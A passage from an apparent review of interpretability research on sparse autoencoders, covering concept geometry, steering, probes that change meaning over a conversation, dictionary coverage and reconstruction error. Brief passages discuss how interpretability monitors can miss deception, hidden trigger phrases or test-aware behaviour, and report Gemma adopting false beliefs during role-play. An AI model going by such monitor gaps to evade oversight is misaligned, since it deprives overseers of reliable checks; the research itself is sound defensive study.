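The team then trained five types of SAE, including Top-k, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts such as temperature, colour, age and year, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the concept's curve the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the curve occupied, so these SAEs were in the dilution regime.

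For temperature, the team used sentences of the form "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", which traced a path from cold to hot. According to Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the study, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of this path, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. The pattern for years was more complicated. Some latents fired every ten years, on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

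Different SAEs divided these curves differently, but on a given curve their latents together encoded much the same positions. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents can span a stable subspace, and may help explain it.

### Putting the pieces back together

If a curve is spread over many latents, researchers can try to find the whole group and examine the space it spans. Engels's team grouped latents that point in similar directions, which worked for weekdays. But this method could miss the two latents that capture the clock face in the example, which are perpendicular, and those for minutes 0 and 30 in the larger dictionaries, which point in opposite directions.

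Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents fire together. They recorded each latent as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fitted an Ising model, a formula that physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here p(s) is the probability of a whole pattern of on and off latents, and the first sum runs over pairs. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Either sign can indicate a shared curve, the negative one because latents for different stretches of the curve should rarely fire at once.

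In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these links clearly separated the three groups, while similarity of direction did not. A simpler measure, how often one latent fires when another does, worked about as well. When run on a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, which encoded how uncertain a scientific measurement was.

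Exclusion is hard to detect for rare latents, though. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them together is weak evidence of a link. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call the grouping a workaround and would prefer a method that learns curves directly.

### Steering along the curve

If the curve is the right description, moving an activation along it should change a model's behaviour more naturally than moving it in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted smooth curves through the average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages, then moved the model's activation from one value to another in small steps.

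Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and halfway along, some unrelated words became more likely than any day. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of that line is 22 per cent as far from the centre as the days are, so it is far from any activation that the model normally produces there. On average, following the curve reduced the difference between the outputs and those the model gives without interference by a factor of 2.8. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage when steering a model's output towards a chosen probability distribution.

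Wurgaft's team also ran the test in reverse, choosing a smooth sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the fitted curves more closely than straight lines did, although the match was only moderate for the concept of age.

These interventions were in layer 28 of 32, near the output, where changing the activation changes the answer fairly directly. When Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday activation in layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. Smooth steering near the output therefore shows that the curve is a good guide to how the model spreads its probabilities there, but it doesn't establish that earlier layers use the positions between days.

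### What does one label miss?

Goodfire reasonably replies that methods based on straight directions remain useful as long as researchers keep their limits in mind. A label like "Cold weather and its effects" is correct about the cold end of the scale, and may be all that someone looking for mentions of freezing weather needs. Latents also help researchers find curves. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes at first, because they didn't know which quantities to look for, and then found the curve through the latents.

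But the two temperature labels don't show that they belong to one scale, or how the model represents a mild day. If both latents are inactive, the model may still be representing 60 degrees with others. A label can also omit part of a latent's range. In the two-latent clock, the passages that activate the height latent most would all be about the start of the hour, so it would probably be labeled "on the hour", even though it also activates at half its maximum strength at a quarter past and a quarter to.

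In the sixty-latent clock, turning up a single latent can also move the vector off the circle. For example, adding 1 to the minute 0 latent when the time is minute 15 gives a vector that points to minute 7.5 and is 41 per cent too long. To reach minute 0 and stay on the circle, a researcher would have to turn down the minute 15 latent as well.

Labels can be too vague to distinguish one latent from another. Gurnee's team saw dozens of latents that seemed to be about line breaks, and could not easily tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The differences became clear only when the team tested the latents on specially wrapped text. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same counter in openly available models and also found cases where automatic labels failed to describe what position latents did.

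Even a complete and accurate set of labels would leave out the comparison between character count and line width. A researcher could describe that comparison accurately as a long list of links between particular count latents and particular width latents, but one rotation explains the whole list. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of the longer description a "complexity tax". They could find the rotation because they knew the exact character count at every token and could wrap text at any width. Collecting examples in order and seeing whether they form a curve is much harder for a concept with no agreed scale, such as how suspicious a model is of a request.

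## Truth over a conversation, and London boroughs: representations that depend on context

Truth is a good concept for testing whether a direction keeps its meaning when the surrounding text changes, because it is easier to score whether a statement is true than how suspicious a request seems. A researcher can train a linear probe on yes-or-no questions with known answers, then test the probe on similar questions at the end of a long conversation. Context can also cause feature extraction to fail when a concept is so rare that no latent forms for it, or when a model builds a representation over hundreds of tokens while the SAE processes one token at a time.

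### A truth probe that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. A probe trained on general questions, such as basic science facts, then scored how factual each answer looked. The margin is the true answer's score minus the false answer's score, summed over all questions. For example, if the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the probe scores "No" at 3 and "Yes" at −3, the question adds 6 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3, because the probe now rates the false answer as more factual.

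They began with a short prompt in which the user says that today is opposite day. Within a few exchanges the margin became negative. This might only mean that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. The team therefore retrained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find a direction that tracked the truth in both.

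The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. The team replayed two scripts as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed positive, but for questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. Gemma's own answers got worse too:

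| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 per cent | 95.0 per cent (both scripts) |
| Consciousness | 86.4 per cent | 36.4 per cent |
| Chakras | 77.8 per cent | 0 per cent |

The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result, because philosophers dispute the answers to some of the consciousness questions, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

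The margin reversed in a similar way when the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so it made little difference who had written the script. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 14B also showed the reversal on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even without a conversation, so the team could not run the longer test on it.

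### Is the model playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues think these results are consistent with the model playing a role. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side that was speaking. Openly fictional text had much less effect, and a story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the margin. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers undid part of the shift. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so Gemma cannot have lost what it had learned about chakras.

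*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes similar evidence from Lu and colleagues, who identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space along which models drift during long conversations. The drift is strongest when the conversation is about the model itself or when the user is vulnerable.

Role-play may explain the reversal. The direction may always have meant something like "true according to the character now speaking", in which case the label "factual" was wrong from the start. The Othello probes had a similar problem, since they worked well for "my piece" and badly for "black piece". Role-play could also explain why one direction tracked the truth on opposite day. A model has to work out the true answer before it can reverse it, but it doesn't need the true answer to play a character who believes in chakras. Whether or not the direction's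 meaning changed, a monitor that used this probe to catch false statements would have passed the false ones about chakras.

A role may also change what a model represents as true, not only its choice of words. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined versions of Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B trained to take on personas from particular eras. Beliefs typical of a persona's era moved towards what the model represents as true, and the shift remained after the researchers removed a direction that reflected only the topic. Unlike Gemma, which had only read a conversation, these models had been trained on their personas.

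Lampinen's team took most of its measurements after the answer, so they cannot show that the truth direction causes the answer. The team also ran a steering test just before the answer, using a direction that makes "Yes" more likely in an empty context. Steering in this direction made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation, but made "Yes" more likely, as expected, after the consciousness conversation. Steering that works in one long conversation is therefore not guaranteed to work in another.

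Anyone relying on such a probe should retest it at several points in the conversation. Each time, they can copy the conversation, add a question with a known answer, read the probe, and discard the copy. The questions have to be about the conversation's topic, because general questions gave no warning in either script.

### One latent, many effects

SAE latents can be as inconsistent as that steering direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure this. For each latent they studied in Gemma-2-2B, they collected up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed it from each, and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed. Removing a latent always subtracts the same direction, scaled by the latent's strength, but later layers process the result together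 with the rest of the context, so the final effect can differ.

The team studied two groups of latents. Value-like latents carry fixed information, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like latents support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only 3 of 239 pointer-like latents changed the scores in one consistent direction. Among value-like latents with enough data, 25 of 10,632 did so across three types of SAE. Depending on the type of SAE, between 14 and 36 per cent of the value-like latents had effects that lay mostly in a few directions.

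These latents still affect the model's performance. In one SAE, removing nine pointer-like latents cut accuracy on a task of matching words to labels from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine similarly active latents chosen at random left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average.

One would expect a latent that helps the model copy to have varied effects, because it has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its function can stay the same while its effect on the vocabulary changes. The result for factual latents is more worrying, because one might expect a latent for France to do much the same thing everywhere. But these results come from one layer of one small model, and more than half of the latents in each group had effects that fitted none of the team's categories.

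Before steering with a latent, a researcher should therefore compare its effects across many contexts, not just look at the average. If a latent raises the score of an honest answer by 3 in 90 contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other 10, the average rise of 2.4 looks like a success.

### Sixty per cent of London's boroughs

Researchers can compare a latent's effects only if the dictionary contains that latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many parts of the city. Yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of the 32 boroughs in their largest dictionary. For each borough, they gave the model a prompt naming it, took the five most active latents at the last token, and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description was specific to that borough. This method would miss a latent outside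 the top five, so the true share may be a little higher.

To see which concepts get latents, the team looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. They counted how often each word appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and the chance fell along an S-shaped curve as concepts became rarer. The chance was 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

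| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | A concept has about an even chance of a latent if it appears once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger thus extended its reach only about twelvefold, because so many of the new latents were dead.

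A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 83 times rarer than the last threshold in the table. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include it. If 65 per cent were dead, as in the largest dictionary, the total would be nearly 3 billion. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, each latent needs 4,096 weights in the encoder and 4,096 in the dictionary, so the SAE would have about 23 trillion weights. If the SAE needed a thousand examples of the concept to learn it, training would take a trillion tokens.

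This estimate extrapolates nearly a hundredfold from a pattern in four categories of simple words. A dictionary without a latent for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The SAE's training text was very similar to Claude's, so the study could not establish whether rare concepts lacked latents because they were rare in the SAE's training text or because they were rare in Claude's.

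### Training on the relevant text

Several later methods avoid the cost by not trying to cover everything. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) introduced specialised SAEs for rare concepts within a chosen subject. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the method searches a large collection for text about the subject, trains on that text, and gives extra weight to examples that the SAE reconstructs badly. If L₁ to L_N are the losses on N examples, it minimises

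(1/t) log[(exp(tL₁) + … + exp(tL_N)) / N]

where t sets how much the bad examples count. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Under an ordinary average, each has a quarter of the influence on training. With t = 1, the worst example has 95 per cent of it.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) keeps an existing dictionary and trains a second SAE on what the first fails to reconstruct in the new subject. Training on text where a concept is more common can greatly reduce the number of latents needed to capture it. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of text about a particular toxin, the rule above suggests that about 100,000 live latents might be enough.

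The speaker and length of an SAE's training texts matter as well as their subject. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) studied SAEs that describe a whole turn of a conversation at once. They compared training on the assistant's turns alone with training on both sides. The assistant-only SAEs had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on the user's turns as on the assistant's. Adding the user's turns to the training data cut that error by more than half. *Decoding Dark Matter* cites an earlier finding that latents trained on texts of one length do not generalize to longer ones. Someone who wants to monitor long chats should therefore train the SAE on long chats that include both speakers.

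### One token at a time

Even with the right text, an SAE ignores the order of the tokens. Shuffling the activations recorded from a story would not change the latents a standard SAE finds for each one. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove that the usual training loss amounts to assuming that the latents active at one token are independent of those active at any other, and that the number of active latents follows the same distribution throughout a text.

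Real activations fit neither assumption. The team found that the estimated number of dimensions the activations occupy rises steadily through a text. A Top-k SAE has the same number of latents available at token 1,000 as at token 10, although there is more to represent. Earlier activations also predict later ones well, with a weighted sum of the previous 500 explaining up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. At the word "and" in the middle of a story, much of the activation therefore represents what has happened so far, and an SAE has to encode that again at every token.

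Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part p and a novel part n. An attention step computes the predictable part as a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE then describes what is left. With D as the shared dictionary, the reconstruction at token t is

x̂ₜ = D(pₜ + nₜ)

and only the novel part pays the sparsity penalty. On Gemma-2-2B, this reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard SAEs did.

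In 50 stories with clear changes of scene, the predictable codes were similar for tokens within one event and much less similar across events. Standard SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word, for example putting different uses of "and" together. In chat transcripts, only the predictable codes clearly separated the user from the assistant, although the team had trained the method on a version of Gemma without chat training.

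The team also tried sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. The predictable codes for the parts of such sentences were related in much the same way as in "The sailors man the boat". A correct reading of the sentence would produce this result, but so would a code that did not reflect the difference in wording.

An intervention gave stronger evidence. The team fed Gemma a long list of words produced by moving at random around a small network of words, in which "apple" might be next to "car". Gemma could learn which words were neighbours only from the list. When the team replaced the predictable code at the last word with the code for another word, Gemma's predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. No other code they tried gave this control over the predictions.

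The main drawback is that the predictable part is not sparse, so it does not provide a short list of latents to label. The method separates out the information from context, but researchers still need another way to interpret it. Training was also unstable on Llama until the team changed the sparsity rule, and the method worked less well in a late layer of that model.

### Averaging over a turn

Der and colleagues average the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn and train an ordinary SAE on the averages. This turn-averaged SAE keeps the labels but loses the order of the tokens within a turn. An SAE with 128 latents active per token produces 128,000 readings for a 1,000-token answer, while a turn-averaged SAE produces about 128. Anthropic, where the work took place, wants such a tool partly because many ordinary latents concern syntax or word choice, which matter little for safety.

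Averaging over tokens favours whatever persists. A topic present at strength 1 on all 100 tokens of a turn has an average strength of 1, while a detail present at strength 5 on a single token has an average of only 0.05. Even an important signal, such as a sign of deception at one token in a 1,000-token answer, would almost vanish from the average.

In a chatbot conversation held out for testing, an assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model under study, processed this answer, the most relevant ordinary latents concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Despite its label, this latent might detect the puzzle rather than the mistake if most answers to such puzzles in the training data were wrong. One could test this by changing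 the answer to 88, which is correct, and checking whether the latent stops firing.

The two types of SAE have different strengths. A language model judge picked the right turn out of ten 95.0 per cent of the time from ordinary latents and 73.9 per cent from turn-averaged ones, since ordinary latents often identify particular words. When asked which list described a turn more completely, the judge chose the turn-averaged list over the same ordinary latents 79.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 50.6 per cent, about chance, when the team supplied the beginning of the judge's reply. A comparison without a judge also favoured turn-averaged latents, but by a small margin.

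Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which half the latents must reconstruct the turn's average and the full set must reconstruct each token. Its error on single tokens was only about 3 per cent higher than that of an ordinary SAE, so a researcher can summarise a turn and lose little detail about its tokens. But each latent still has a fixed direction. If a direction changes its meaning between the second turn and the tenth, as the truth direction seemed to do in Gemma, averaging within each turn will not reveal the change.

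### Contexts that nobody thought to include

Retesting a probe, comparing a latent's effects and training on relevant text all require someone to choose the contexts. Lampinen's team added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data because they had seen it fail on them, but it then failed in another kind of conversation. Hoang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the contexts they sampled. Someone must also choose a subject before searching for relevant text to train on.

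A larger random sample helps only if the context turns up in it. If a context occurs once in a billion tokens, a test on 100 million tokens has about a 10 per cent chance of including it, and the test would need about 3 billion tokens for a 95 per cent chance. A hidden trigger phrase planted in a model may never occur in ordinary text. Testers also cannot easily create a situation in which the model represents that nobody is testing it.

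A sudden rise in reconstruction error suggests that the activations are unlike those in the training data. It can sometimes alert researchers to a context they had not thought to test, as it would have for the SAEs trained only on the assistant's turns. But a low error does not show that the labels still apply, because a dictionary can reconstruct an activation accurately even after one of its directions has come to mean something else.

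## GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku: what the extracted features leave out

Reconstruction error is not especially low for large language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million latents that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. It is a Top-k SAE trained on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer about five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7 per cent of its latents were dead, compared with roughly 65 per cent in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Even so, GPT-4 predicted text noticeably worse when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

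### 98 per cent of the performance, or 10 per cent of the compute

To find out how much the missing part matters, Gao's team ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activation, so that the later layers received only what the dictionary had kept. They then measured how far the loss rose. Many papers report this on a scale that runs from 0, for the loss with an activation of all zeros, to 100 per cent, for the model's normal loss:

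share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on a scale where the original activation scores 100 and an activation of all zeros scores 0. But all zeros make the model's predictions far worse, so even a poor reconstruction can score highly. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the dictionary's reconstructions. They put it at 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

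Both figures describe the same rise in loss. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's normal loss is 2 and its loss with zeros is 12. A score of 98.2 per cent means that the dictionary adds 1.8 per cent of the gap of 10, which brings the loss to 2.18. The model then gives the correct token about 16 per cent less probability on average. Large models improve slowly with more training, so getting from 2.18 to 2 might well take ten times as much compute.

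The compute figure gives a better idea of what the dictionary loses, but it can also mislead. GPT-4 with one damaged layer may make different mistakes from a smaller model. The same rise in loss also corresponds to more lost compute for a better model, because its last improvements took more compute. The 10 per cent figure is for a single layer, and replacing several layers at once would probably lose more.

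A larger dictionary would help, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction errors of many dictionaries, and the fit was much better when the formula included some error that remains however large the dictionary is. With 128 latents active per token, this remaining error is about 18 per cent of the variation in the activations. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise.

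Papers on newer dictionaries mostly report the share of variation explained, not the lost compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. It had 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, and explained 85 per cent of the variation. That is well above the 65 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet, but Gemma-2-2B is a much smaller model, and larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

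### What the error contains

The error on a given token is a vector, the activation minus its reconstruction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied these vectors from 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the activation. On new activations, these maps accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar fit for the error's squared length usually accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of its variation.

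Missing features would produce errors that a linear map can predict. If a dictionary has no latent for sarcasm, its error on a sarcastic text includes the activation's full sarcasm component. A linear map can predict this component by measuring the activation's length along the sarcasm direction. It cannot predict errors that appear suddenly, such as when a latent wrongly switches on because its score crosses a threshold.

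Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into a linear part and a nonlinear part. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, as expected if larger dictionaries capture missing features. The nonlinear part hardly changed when the number of active latents was fixed, although it did fall in some other layers. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Searching for better latent strengths, instead of using the SAE's simple encoder, reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

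The nonlinear part raised the model's loss about as much as expected from its size, so it is not harmless noise, but these experiments don't establish what it is. Engels and colleagues suggest giving the SAE an extra channel for directions it fails to learn. That might improve the reconstruction, but researchers still wouldn't know what those directions mean.

They also found that larger dictionaries tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. A researcher can therefore use a small dictionary, which takes less compute to train, to predict where a large one will do badly.

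### A small direction can decide an answer

Suppose an activation has a squared length of 1,000 and the dictionary explains 90 per cent of it, leaving out a part with a squared length of 100. Suppose also that one component of the missing part has a squared length of 1, and that later layers use it to choose between "yes" and "no". If they multiply it by 4 when they score the two answers, it changes the odds of "yes" over "no" by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A dictionary that also learned this component's direction would explain 90.1 per cent of the activation, and few people comparing the two dictionaries would notice the difference.

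The ordinary sparsity penalty can also make an SAE leave such a direction out. It lowers every activation by λ/2, so when λ is 2, a direction at strength 10 still gets an activation of 9, but one at strength 1 gets 0.

The missing part could contain a hundred perpendicular directions of this size, or nothing of interest. Error does damage in proportion to its size, but that finding is an average over many tokens, so it doesn't show which is true.

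### Circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Reconstruction error also limits attempts to explain how a model arrives at an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the line-length study. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build a "replacement model" by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. Each of the transcoder's latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A researcher can then follow the computation from one labelled latent to the next.

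Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of online notes on the paper, reports that even with the largest transcoder, the replacement model on its own matched the original model's top next-token prediction on only 50 per cent of prompts. The researchers therefore make a local version for each prompt they study. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that the local version adds the reconstruction error back in, so that every MLP output is the same as in the original. It also keeps the attention patterns fixed, so each attention head copies from the same earlier tokens in the same proportions as in the original. The effect of one latent on another is then a simple multiplication, and the researchers can draw all these effects as arrows in an attribution graph.

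The error added back to the transcoder's output appears in the graph as error nodes. These have arrows leading out but none leading in, because the transcoder can't be used to trace where the error came from. Suppose a latent for saying "Austin" receives 3 from a latent for Texas, 1 from a latent for capital cities and 4 from error nodes. The inputs add up to the full total of 8, but the graph doesn't show what produced half of it.

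Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found, for example, that when Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represents Texas before answering Austin. When they replaced the Texas latents with California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. But they found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In its public summary, Anthropic described the method as shedding light on part of what happens when Claude responds.

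Attribution graphs also leave out how attention heads select which tokens to copy from, because the attention patterns are held fixed. When a model matches the tag on Bob's name with the tag on his country, for example, the graph would show that information about Thailand reached the answer, but not why the attention head selected Thailand over France. It would also omit the rotation that Haiku uses to compare the character count with the line width, since that takes place in attention heads too.

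A graph can also misrepresent the steps a model takes to reach its answer. Suppose layer 1 computes A, layer 2 uses A to compute B, and layer 3 uses B to compute C. A cross-layer latent for A can produce the outputs of all three layers, which lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent is active instead of three. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small logical model whose circuit is known, and gives preliminary evidence of something similar in language models. The graph would still predict the right answer, but a researcher who relied on it would wrongly expect that changing B has no effect on C.

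### Latents against ordinary probes

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful if the part it keeps is easier to work with than the raw activation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team expected a probe using only a few interpretable latents to work better than an ordinary linear probe on kinds of text absent from its training data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post from the team, reports that this prediction was mostly wrong.

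Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison on 113 datasets, summarised in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). They tried conditions in which latents might have an advantage, such as few training examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Probes on SAE latents still did worse than plain logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe.

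This is not very surprising, because an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. The latents can only make that information easier to use, and they lose some of it to reconstruction error. With enough labelled examples, a probe can find a useful direction in the activation without the SAE.

### Would a random dictionary do as well?

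Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that were partly random. They made three kinds:

- In a frozen decoder, the dictionary consists of random directions that never change.
- In a frozen encoder, the directions that the latents read are random, so it is largely chance what each latent responds to.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

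These are their headline scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a label when its latent fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with very few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The table understates how much training matters, because the 0.79 comes from a soft-frozen decoder, which training can still change considerably. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Training can turn that direction until the cosine is about 0.6 without breaking the 0.8 rule. Dictionaries that stayed completely random did clearly worse on most tests, explaining only 58 per cent of the variation and scoring between 0.57 and 0.62 on changing facts. In classification,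 however, a random dictionary equalled a trained one at 0.70 in one comparison, since some of the 73,728 latents will match a topic by chance.

The team's test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones, and the Top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent. Real dictionaries also miss rare concepts, as with the London boroughs, but here the researchers knew every feature and could count the missing ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

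### How reliable are the scores?

Most comparisons between types of SAE rely on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin, who also led the work on absorption, audited six of its tests. He repeated each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked other SAEs' scores during training, and checked three tests on artificial data with known features.

Two tests did badly. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe can still recognise the others from the model's activations. Spurious correlation removal takes a probe that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, and measures how much of the association disappears when the latents for gender are switched off. At some settings, both tests gave SAEs lower scores the longer the SAEs trained. On the artificial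 data, spurious correlation removal at its standard setting ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Some scores were also very noisy. Targeted probe perturbation gave an average score of 0.094 with 50 latents switched off, but two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.083 for anyone to be confident that one was better.

The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing, which classifies text using a few latents, on the same 113 datasets, but it still didn't reliably detect small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and calculated 34 different scores. Only seven scores showed differences between the versions that were clearly greater than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each round of training.

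Small differences from the random baselines may be noise. Chanin estimates that scores from two single runs of the standard sparse probing test with one latent must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful, and 0.72 and 0.69 differ by only 0.03. He did not audit the absorption score, so his results don't affect the large improvement that Matryoshka SAEs made on it.

### Steering with better labels

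AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, ranked SAEs behind several simple methods for steering, although the Golden Gate Bridge latent had made steering look like a strength of SAEs. One of these methods takes the average activation on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and steers with the difference. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. A language model judge gives each text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent and helpful answer that leaves out the concept gets 0.

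Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result underrates SAEs. AxBench relied on labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a latent in Gemma 2 9B that was active on posts with the tag and mostly inactive on others. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. These latents steered less well than prompting, but on several of the sites they did about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights.

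The improvement probably came from selecting the latents, not from the separate tuning, because 100 randomly chosen latents with their usual labels did about as badly as in AxBench. The result therefore applies to concepts that have a well-matched latent, and a particular concept may not have one. The method also needs labelled posts, which a researcher could use to calculate an average difference without training an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model. They see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a label describes what a latent does.

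### DeepMind changes course

By the time this reply appeared, DeepMind's team had already made SAEs a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to lower the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. The team later thought this had been a mistake. Nobody could say what a lower error meant for practical use, or how low it had to be. The team learned more from concrete tasks such as detecting harmful intent, where the results were mostly disappointing.

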